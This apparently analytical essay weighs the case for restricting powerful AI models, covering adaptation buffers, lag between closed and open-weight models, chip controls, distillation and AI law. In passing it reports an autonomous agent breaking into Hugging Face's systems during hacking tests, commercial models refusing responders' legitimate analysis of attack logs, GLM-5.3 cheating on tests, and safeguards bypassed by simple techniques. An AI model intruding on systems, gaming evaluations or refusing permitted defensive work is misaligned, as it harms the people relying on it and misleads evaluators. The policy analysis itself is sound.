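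In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) examine when restricting a capability is justified. The case for restriction is stronger when other measures are inadequate, the possible harm is large, and legitimate users are little affected. In a shorter summary, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, they prefer measures that reduce or punish harm where these work, but expect access restrictions to become more necessary as models improve.

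*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes the strictest version of containment. They want governments to track advanced chips the way they track enriched uranium, companies to protect weights from terrorists and disloyal employees, and safeguards to stop malicious customers. They also propose an international ban on publishing the weights of models that match expert virologists. They don't try to keep models from rival superpowers, because security at that level could take years and would drive away many of the foreign researchers US companies depend on.

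Toner accepts that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society can't yet reliably prevent them. But much of the case for permanent containment depends on the stronger claim that society will remain unable to prevent them reliably.

### Means and motive

In 2021, two researchers changed MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program, to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. Anderljung and Hazell recount that the program, running on a 2015 MacBook, listed more than 40,000 toxins within hours. It predicted that some would be deadlier than known chemical weapons such as VX.

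However, a biological attack takes more than a list of molecules. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that it also requires materials, specialized equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments can intervene at each of these points without controlling any AI model.

This is a good objection to treating every dangerous answer as a catastrophe, but a better model may also help with the later steps, such as working out why an experiment failed. The objection is weaker for hacking, because a model can attack its target directly. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how an autonomous agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests of hacking ability, which it had run with reduced safeguards.

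The premise about motive seems open to doubt because so few groups have tried to kill thousands of strangers. Hendrycks and colleagues' main example is three decades old. The cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000.

But the argument doesn't depend on there being many attackers. Suppose 50 million people can use a model and one in ten million of them, or five people, would attempt a mass attack. If each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding in a given year, there would be one success every 200 years on average. If the model raises that chance to 5%, there would be one every four years. The size of that increase, which the marginal-risk test is meant to measure, matters much more than the exact number of would-be attackers.

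### Can defences keep up?

Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage in biology and critical infrastructure. A pathogen can spread faster than scientists can develop a treatment. Infrastructure operators often leave known software flaws unfixed for years, because they can't stop the plant or because the software's developer has gone out of business. A hacker who made thousands of digital thermostats switch on and off together could burn out electrical transformers that take years to replace.

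Kapoor and Narayanan reply with the history of the internet. Self-spreading malware did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing software automatically and improving how they distributed patches, and nobody had to restrict access to computers. Automated tools that anyone can download have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. They came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

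How well defences keep up depends on the target. This history is reassuring for web browsers, which update themselves, but less so for a water plant's control system. It is a poor guide to biology, because defenders can't patch the human body.

Society can also defend against an attack by limiting the damage it does. Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. For an attack on a power grid, avoidance includes international cooperation to catch hackers, which makes an attempt riskier for them. Defence means finding and fixing flaws before hackers get in. Remedy includes backup power for hospitals and practising how to restart the grid. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an attacker needs only one overlooked flaw, but this applies to keeping hackers out, and a working generator can keep a hospital running through some attacks that succeed.

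Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep adapting, which means identifying new risks, choosing and carrying out responses, and checking whether they worked. The best reply from supporters of containment is that governments are bad at this. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves concede that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US government has a poor record on all of these. Restrictions look attractive partly because a president can impose them alone.

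### How long the buffer lasts

Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability the adaptation buffer. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. If the capability becomes available when training it becomes affordable, then

buffer in years = log(first cost ÷ affordable cost) ÷ log(factor by which the cost falls each year).

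Suppose a capability first costs $1 billion to train and becomes widely available once it costs $1 million. If the cost falls by a factor of 3 a year, the buffer between those two points is log(1,000) ÷ log(3), or about 6.3 years. If it falls by a factor of 10 a year, the buffer is 3 years.

The slower rate is close to how fast costs fell after GPT-3. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training OpenAI's model cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the cost, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Prices for using models have fallen much faster, but that helps only people who already have access to one.

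The buffer ends early if a single developer that can spend $200 million trains a model with the capability and releases the weights, because others can then use that model without waiting for the training cost to fall to $1 million.

| Fall in training cost | Until it costs $1 million | With six months' extra delay | Until a publisher with $200 million can afford it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 6.3 years | 6.8 years | 1.5 years |
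| 10 times a year | 3 years | 3.5 years | 0.7 years |

A six-month delay therefore adds only 8% to the longest buffer in the table but about 70% to the shortest. The value of the extra time depends on how defenders use it. Utilities that can secure 2% of their vulnerable systems each month would protect another 12% in six months, but they would protect none if nobody had paid them to start.

Better forecasting also lengthens the buffer, because defenders can start preparing before models fully have the capability. Toner's example is trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon. Defenders could stockpile protective equipment, develop antivirals that work against many viruses, and help infrastructure companies rework their security. Toner warns that this could still fail if AI advances very fast and several new threats arrive within a few years.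 A new technique could also make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

The falling cost is also why Toner objects to lasting non-proliferation. If the cost keeps falling by a factor of 3 a year, it will drop from $1 million to $10,000 in about four years, and the government would then have to monitor private individuals.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose building some controls into chips. A chip could report its rough location by measuring signal delays, stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a digital licence, or refuse to connect to unapproved chips. They present these features as a supplement to export controls and don't expect perfect security. Toner thinks the features are promising for checking agreements about large data centres but is pessimistic about using them against terrorists, who may need only a few chips.

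### Where restricted demand goes

People who lose access to a model may look for another one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restrictions without supervised alternatives push them towards unapproved tools, foreign providers and smuggled chips, so regulators see less of what they do. In December 2025, for example, the US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organization had prohibited.

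This evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that the restrictions make things worse. The survey covers employees using ordinary public tools, and the smuggling case doesn't show how many would-be buyers gave up. Regulators also see very little of what people do with legally downloaded models, so banning open weights would hide little that they can see now. The displacement argument is more convincing for hosted services, whose providers can monitor use.

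The paper itself proposes allowing open weights but building oversight into the hardware, for example with chips that can prove what they are running. This would need much of the technology that Hendrycks and colleagues want for containment, and would pose similar risks to privacy. A more immediate remedy is to subsidize monitored cloud access. Most legitimate users would then have little reason to leave it, although determined attackers still would.

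### Which actors a restriction delays

Commey turns the question of substitutes into a formal model. A laboratory has already trained a model with both harmful and beneficial uses, and can choose between four policies:

- controlled access, usually through hosting;
- early access for selected defenders, then publication;
- open weights with safeguards;
- open weights with minimal restrictions.

Sophisticated adversaries, such as states, and ordinary defenders, such as small hospitals, look for substitutes if they can't get a powerful model. They might distil it, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers have few such options.

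Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute for a restricted model at a constant rate, independently of each other. If a group's rate is λ per year, the chance that it still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). In the illustrative baseline, λ is 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year of restriction, the chance of still lacking a substitute is 39% for an adversary and 50% for a defender. Publishing the model at that point would therefore help defenders more than adversaries, if both find it equally useful.

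The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, their chances of still lacking a substitute are 82% and 22%, so restriction mostly holds back adversaries. Neither case is enough to decide whether to publish, because publication is irreversible and gives opportunistic attackers almost the whole capability.

The model also gives the chance that a selected defender deploys protection before either publication or an adversary's success in finding a substitute:

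chance of a head start = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy, λ is the adversaries' rate, and τ is the length of early access in years. With Commey's baseline values (μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95), six months of early access gives a 60% chance and a year gives 70%. Doubling μ raises the six-month figure to 80%. Helping the first recipients install their patches faster can therefore do more good than making everyone else wait longer.

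Commey then compared the policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These figures are not probabilities that each policy is right. The share for controlled access rose to 32.3% with wider ranges for the assumptions and fell to 7.7% with narrower ones. The inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the most important ones, including how long sophisticated attackers take to find a substitute.

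The Hugging Face break-in shows how restrictions on models can obstruct defenders. The company's response team wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but commercial models refused because the material contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers. One incident can't show how often this happens. Publishing the strongest models is one possible solution, but Commey also suggests an emergency mode in which providers lift some safeguards for incident responders whose identity they have confirmed.

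### Whether cheap models catch up

Another formal model predicts that money will buy less and less of an advantage. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leading developer with a "meek" one that never spends more than $1,000 on training. They measure both by loss, the error a model makes when predicting text, and assume that

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

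where C is effective training compute. The small exponent means that each further reduction in loss takes much more compute than the last, and no amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7.

Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, so each year both developers get about 3.9 times as much effective compute for the same money. The leader also multiplies its spending by 3.6 each year. If both start at $1,000, the formula gives a gap in loss that peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years, the leader is spending more than $300 million, but the gap has shrunk to about 0.09.

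Under these assumptions, the adaptation buffer grows even though the two developers' models can become almost equally good at predicting text. The meek developer matches the leader's year-five model only in year ten, nearly five years later, and the delay is longer for capabilities that appear later. This is because the leader spends more on each new level of performance, so the cost has further to fall before the meek developer can afford it.

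The shrinking gap in loss may also hide important differences in ability. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a tiny improvement in prediction can reflect a major new skill, such as arithmetic, and that a small edge can decide a contest. They are unsure whether their model applies to reinforcement learning, which can teach abilities that don't come from imitating human text.

People who only want to run a model catch up much sooner. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the price of using a model of a given quality falls ninefold each year, so a user with a small fixed budget can soon afford a model close to the best. This requires someone to sell access or publish the weights, so decisions about release can matter more than the cost of training.

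Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on training compute may not keep advanced capabilities rare. To keep them rare, regulators would have to monitor far more systems or also control data, algorithms and research. The researchers see a "governance window" while large developers are still well ahead. During this period, rules can target a few companies, and trusted organizations can learn to handle powerful models safely, though those organizations could also use the time to accumulate power.

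### The cost to liberty and competition

Anderljung and Hazell express the trade-off between preventing misuse and preserving legitimate use as the product of two ratios. The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The targetedness ratio is, in simplified form, the share of that harm a measure prevents divided by the share of legitimate value it destroys. If the product is above 1, the harm the measure prevents exceeds the legitimate value it destroys.

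Suppose a model's misuse does half as much harm as its legitimate use does good, so the value ratio is 0.5. A filter that prevents 60% of the harm and destroys 3% of the value has a targetedness ratio of 20, and the product of the two ratios is 10. Withholding the weights might prevent 30% of the harm but also destroy 30% of the value. The product would be only 0.5, so the value lost would exceed the harm prevented.

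If the expected harm were a hundred times greater, the product for withholding the weights would be 50, so severe enough harm can justify even a blunt restriction. But if determined attackers found substitutes and the restriction prevented only 3% of the harm, the product would fall to 5. Estimates of severity and displacement can change the answer more than any detail of the rule.

These ratios leave out some political downsides. Kapoor and Narayanan want a higher burden of proof for "extraordinary" interventions, which they identify by three features: the government acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features an intervention has, the better the justification it needs, particularly if investing in resilience could achieve the same aim. Lutnick's June 2026 letter to Anthropic had all three. Kapoor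 and Narayanan consider export controls on chips a modest intervention and voluntary tests before release relatively mild.

Opponents of containment cite encryption as their main precedent. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory access for law enforcement and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and online banking and shopping now depend on encryption. The precedent is a good warning about how far officials may go, but it is less useful for deciding whether to publish a model that designs pathogens, because encryption mainly protects people.

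Restrictions also affect competition, so companies are not neutral judges of their own release policies. Commey notes that a laboratory that withholds weights earns subscription income and keeps control of its customers, even if this delays no attacker. It may therefore restrict access more than is good for society. A company may also release a model too freely, to win users or undercut a rival, while other people suffer the harm from misuse.

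Countries without large data centres have fewer alternatives if the leading companies refuse them access. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered chips used for AI. Elsewhere, a ban on open weights would leave hospitals and public agencies more dependent on foreign providers.

### How much time to buy

The two camps agree more than they appear to, since both see some value in delaying the spread of powerful models. Toner supports keeping new frontier models private for a while, so that open equivalents arrive months or years later. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release for the same reason. Anderljung and colleagues would hold a model back only until developers can deploy it safely. Toner has found that many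 advocates of non-proliferation, when pressed, want a delay of only a year or two. They expect AI to advance very fast, and they worry at least as much about losing control of it as about terrorists using it.

They disagree about how long to delay the spread of powerful models, and how much loss of liberty and concentration of power to accept in return. A six-month delay needs the cooperation of only the few developers at the frontier, and everyone else gets access afterwards. A ten-year ban needs surveillance of everyone who can afford to train or run the model, and it leaves the best systems with a few companies and governments for the whole decade. A ban could also lead governments to neglect their defences, and Kapoor and Narayanan warn that one breakthrough in cheap training could then expose all of a country's weaknesses at once.

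The case for restricting powerful models for a long time is stronger in biology than in hacking. New vaccines and disease monitoring can take years, one engineered pathogen could kill millions, and few legitimate users need a model's help to make a virus more dangerous. In hacking, defenders need much the same abilities as attackers, and many defenders can fix their software within months of getting access to a model.

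## Evidence on how far the rules limit spread

A law that delays the spread of a hacking model gives defenders more time, but a delay that follows a law may have other causes. To test a law's effect, a researcher needs a measure of how far the model's abilities have spread, the date the law became binding, and an estimate of what would have happened without it. Suppose open-weight models trail closed ones by six months before a law takes effect and by eight months a year later. If a chip shortage alone would have increased the lag to seven and a half months, the law added only about two weeks.

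Several organizations now carefully measure how long abilities take to spread, and the dates of the rules are in the statutes. There is the least evidence about what would have happened without the law. The published comparisons mostly describe how fast abilities spread under the laws, company decisions and costs that existed at the time.

An average lag can also hide large differences between groups, which Commey wants measured separately. It can hide differences between tasks too, since a downloaded model may be able to find software flaws but not carry out a whole intrusion by itself.

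### The lag between closed and open-weight models

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score for each model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the overall leader was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. Epoch counts the leader as not significantly better if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of recalculations based on random resamples of the benchmark results.

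On 1 March 2026, for example, the top open-weight model was Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 148.2. OpenAI's GPT-5, which led from its release on 7 August 2025 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, had scored 150.0, a difference within the margin of error. If Kimi K2.5 counts as having caught up with GPT-5, the lag on 1 March was about three and a half months, counted from the day GPT-5 lost the lead. If it has to score higher than GPT-5, the lag was nearly seven months, counted from GPT-5's release.

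The lag averaged four months over the whole period, or six months on the stricter test. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

The US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI 2026). In July, it found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, was similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking, at about the same level as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

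The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability with short tasks and "cyber ranges". Each short task tests a particular skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. The ranges are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and almost seven months behind on the ranges. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch's own estimate for the newer GLM-5.3.

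| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available each day | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on full attacks |
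| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These figures may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch notes that such models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, so the true frontier may be further ahead than the public one. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model reached some of its correct answers by cheating when the security firm Irregular tested it. A benchmark that checks only the final answer would count those as successes.

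A smaller error is in the other direction, because AISI did not try to get the best performance out of the open models, whereas a determined attacker would.

The lag results mainly from training costs and companies' choices about whether to publish weights. If Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek stopped publishing theirs, the lag would start to grow even if training costs kept falling.

These figures show no clear effect of the AI Act, whose duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025. Epoch's general lag grew slightly after that, from three months to four, but AISI's hacking lag shrank from 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months for those it tested in 2026. Regulation may have slowed the followers, but that would not explain why the hacking lag shrank.

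#### From the data centre to the desktop

An open-weight model is harder to control once it runs on an ordinary computer, because the user no longer needs to rent chips from a company that could check who they are. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier models' performance within a year. This results from falling costs, but a small model that matches last year's frontier on general benchmarks may still know less about a specialist subject.

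Running a long attack at home is also slow. AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges. A home computer that processed 500 tokens a second, counting both input and output, would need more than two days to process that many. That delay would deter few serious criminals, and renting is cheap. AISI estimated that an attempt of this length cost about $85 with either of the Claude Opus models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

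### How long Claude Mythos Preview stayed ahead

Anthropic's decision to limit Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing, comes closer to testing whether restricting access limits spread. The restriction began on a clear date, 7 April 2026, and other developers' models have since been evaluated on some of the same tasks.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level tasks. No model had solved any task at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

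OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and some commentators concluded that Anthropic's lead had lasted just over two weeks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks to check this. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. The two had looked equal partly because some testers had used a weaker early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because scores on several benchmarks were too close to the maximum to separate the models.

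The lead was clearest in exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack, and much less clear in finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organizations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on finding them. When the model examined curl, a heavily audited piece of free software, it found one minor flaw and reported four false positives.

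#### When open models caught up

Open-weight models were close behind at finding flaws within months. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that two security firms, Semgrep and Graphistry, had found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading US models at finding vulnerabilities and investigating incidents. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) pointed out that this supported a narrow claim about assisting analysts, not broad parity with the Mythos models. GLM-5.2 reached only step 11 of "The Last Ones" on average.

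Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closer in July. A joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, less than four months after Mythos Preview first did. It averaged 17 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview in April and 28.5 for the best US models by July. It also failed to take full control of the target in any of 41 exploit-building tasks, while the leading models did so in about 20. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found it clearly better than GLM-5.2 but recorded no verified solutions on the harder set of problems.

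By September, Anthropic considered the gap in exploit development closed. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 as strong at building complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in showing that open ones are dangerous, but a separate experiment by Epoch supports the paper's main point. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

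Barry's estimate leaves some doubt about whether GLM-5.3 had fully caught up. Six to seven months before mid-October is March or April, which could be just before or just after Mythos Preview.

The clearest match came in November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found it about as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three new and better-defended ranges. Epoch rates Mythos 5 as modestly better than Mythos Preview, so an open-weight model had probably reached the April level within about seven months. Anthropic had predicted in June that many developers would have such models in 6 to 12 months, and the first open ones arrived a little sooner.

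#### What Anthropic's restriction added

Anthropic's restriction, which no law required, delayed general access to a model of this class by about two months, not seven. Anthropic had never published a model's weights, so the realistic alternative in April was to sell hosted access with filters, which it did on 9 June with Fable 5.

The open-weight models came later because Z.ai and Moonshot needed time to build them. Withholding Mythos Preview may have slowed the two companies further because they couldn't distil it, but nobody outside those companies can say by how much.

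Defenders in Glasswing used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. However, a vulnerability stays dangerous until users install the fix. In the Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 worked backwards from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. An attacker can therefore use a fix to find the vulnerability, and an open-weight model makes it much cheaper to exploit that vulnerability before users get the update.

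Closed models, meanwhile, have kept improving. Zero Energy, a harder AISI range, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run. AISI thinks open models still trail closed ones by roughly as long as before, so the models that criminals can download are improving too.

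#### The export order of June 2026

The Commerce Department's order took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline for 18 days, immediately cutting off lawful users and any criminals who were using the models. But Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days into the suspension, and the order had no power over that release. GLM-5.2 was weaker than the suspended models, so the order may still have kept some capabilities from attackers during those weeks. The available figures don't show whether any attack failed or was delayed as a result.

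### Chips

Chip controls, which began in 2022, have the longest record of any rule in this field. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity shipped since that year has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

The gap between individual sites can be wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity for such sites. The main constraint is that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

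US export rules cause some of this gap. They keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, and controls on manufacturing equipment make it harder for Chinese factories to produce their own. But American companies also had more money to spend, and Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying the H200 chips that Washington had agreed to sell. To isolate the effect of the controls, a researcher would have to estimate how many chips Chinese companies would have bought in a free market.

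The gap in chips has produced a much smaller gap in model performance. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 11 times as much as Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10²⁴). Yet Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5's score less than six months later. At the rate of efficiency improvement that Epoch's researchers found in 2024, six months of progress should have cut the compute needed by less than half, but Kimi K2.5 used about 91% less than GPT-5. Faster efficiency gains, distillation or tuning for the benchmarks could explain the difference. The GPT-5 estimate is also speculative, so the true ratio may be smaller.

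#### Smuggling, renting and substitution

Smuggling weakens the controls, but its scale is very uncertain. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to support a precise claim about how well the controls work.

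Figures from court cases are firmer but smaller. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that the network US prosecutors broke up in December 2025 took about eight months to smuggle the $160 million worth of chips. At an illustrative $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. If one buyer had them all, they could train a model above the EU's compute threshold in about six weeks, on the same assumptions as before. A single undetected network can therefore matter, even though its chips are a tiny share of the world's total.

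The Megaspeed case shows why smuggling can be hard to distinguish from lawful business. In October 2025, *The New York Times* reported that US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's products, had helped Chinese firms get around the controls. Nvidia replied that its own checks had found no sign of diverted chips. The officials' suspicion and Nvidia's reply could both be right if Chinese customers rented the chips remotely. The new US rule on remote access took effect only in November 2026, too recently for anyone to measure its impact.

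Chinese companies can also switch to domestic chips. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Handling live traffic means running a finished model. Training a frontier model is harder because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks without serious faults. The controls are partly responsible for the switch because they gave Chinese companies a strong reason to make it, and the switch will weaken the controls over time.

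### Distillation and theft

Most evidence on distillation comes from the companies that say they are its victims. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy office worker could reach in a few months. A limit on each account's use would have caught little of this, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts.

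If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens of answers, the total would be 32 billion tokens, about a third of the amount in the earlier example of a distilled model and certainly enough to influence a student model's training. But we can't infer from this total how much the answers improved the student models, because the same companies also have capable researchers and their own data.

The US government has made similar accusations. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The outlet sees Kimi K3's weak hacking results as consistent with distillation. A model trained on another model's answers might well learn less about hacking if the other model refuses to answer questions about it. But the results would also be weak if Moonshot had put less effort into training Kimi K3 to hack.

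Suspicions based only on a model's behaviour are even weaker. Axios reported that Graphistry's researchers suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of two US models, and Z.ai did not respond. Two models can give similar answers because one was trained on the other's output, or because both were trained on the same websites, which now contain a lot of chatbot text. Account records are better evidence, but the accuser usually holds them.

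So far, these cases mainly show the effects of company choices, because developers close suspicious accounts under their own terms of service and no AI law in force requires them to.

The best-documented cases of theft involve insiders and authorized recipients. In January 2024, an employee of an early Mistral customer leaked the weights of a Mistral model online. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential documents about the company's AI chips and data centres. The conviction shows that the law can punish theft, but it came more than two years after Ding had copied the files, so it could deter others but not undo the transfer.

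These cases can't show how common theft is. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and a company that does notice has reasons to keep quiet.

### The AI Act and the state laws

The AI Act's duties on new models apply from 2 August 2025, the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, and California's SB 53 applies from 1 January 2026. Researchers can compare releases before and after these dates, but it is hard to identify the ones that the laws changed. A company that delays or weakens a model because of a legal duty rarely announces it, and may have several other reasons for doing so.

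Some companies have openly withheld models from Europe, though older laws seem to have been the main cause. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was "unpredictable". Its dispute with regulators at the time was mostly about training on Europeans' posts, which is a matter of privacy law. When Meta released Llama 3.2 that September, the licence for the models that handle images excluded people and companies based in the EU.

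The law affected how the models were released but did almost nothing to slow their spread, because anyone outside Europe could download the weights and copy them. It most affected European companies that obeyed the licence.

#### Safety plans and releases in California

A change in what companies publish is easier to see. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites the International AI Safety Report's finding that the number of companies with published frontier safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025. The AI Act's duties began that year, and companies knew by September that California would soon require such documents. But the leading developers started publishing them in 2023, when no law required it, and more companies promised to do so at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, so some of the increase would have happened without the rules.

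A published safety plan doesn't necessarily delay a model's release. In February 2026, the watchdog group The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI denied that its framework required them in this case. SB 53 did allow outsiders to allege a breach of the law, whereas previously they could have accused the company only of breaking a promise.

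#### Models the thresholds miss

The rules may have little effect on the spread of open models, partly because many of the best ones fall below the compute thresholds. Epoch's estimates of training compute for five leading open-weight models from July 2025 to January 2026 are all well under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the EU threshold |
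|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (July version) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 48% |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 42% |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 44% |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 58% |

None of these models would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities under the AI Act, and none comes near California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The developers probably didn't choose these sizes to avoid regulation, since a company could have used nearly twice as much compute and still stayed outside the EU's top tier. Limited budgets, scarce chips and the wish to make a model cheap to run are simpler explanations.

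Later models may be larger, and the Commission can designate a smaller one for its abilities. GLM-5.3 is an obvious candidate for closer scrutiny. Z.ai had released it by mid-September 2026, within weeks of the Commission gaining its enforcement powers. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Any concern Z.ai had about the new powers did not lead it to withhold the model or protect it well.

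The AI Office may eventually have better evidence than anyone else. It could compare the notifications it receives before large training runs with what companies later put on the market, identify models that were released late, with new restrictions or not at all, and ask the providers why.
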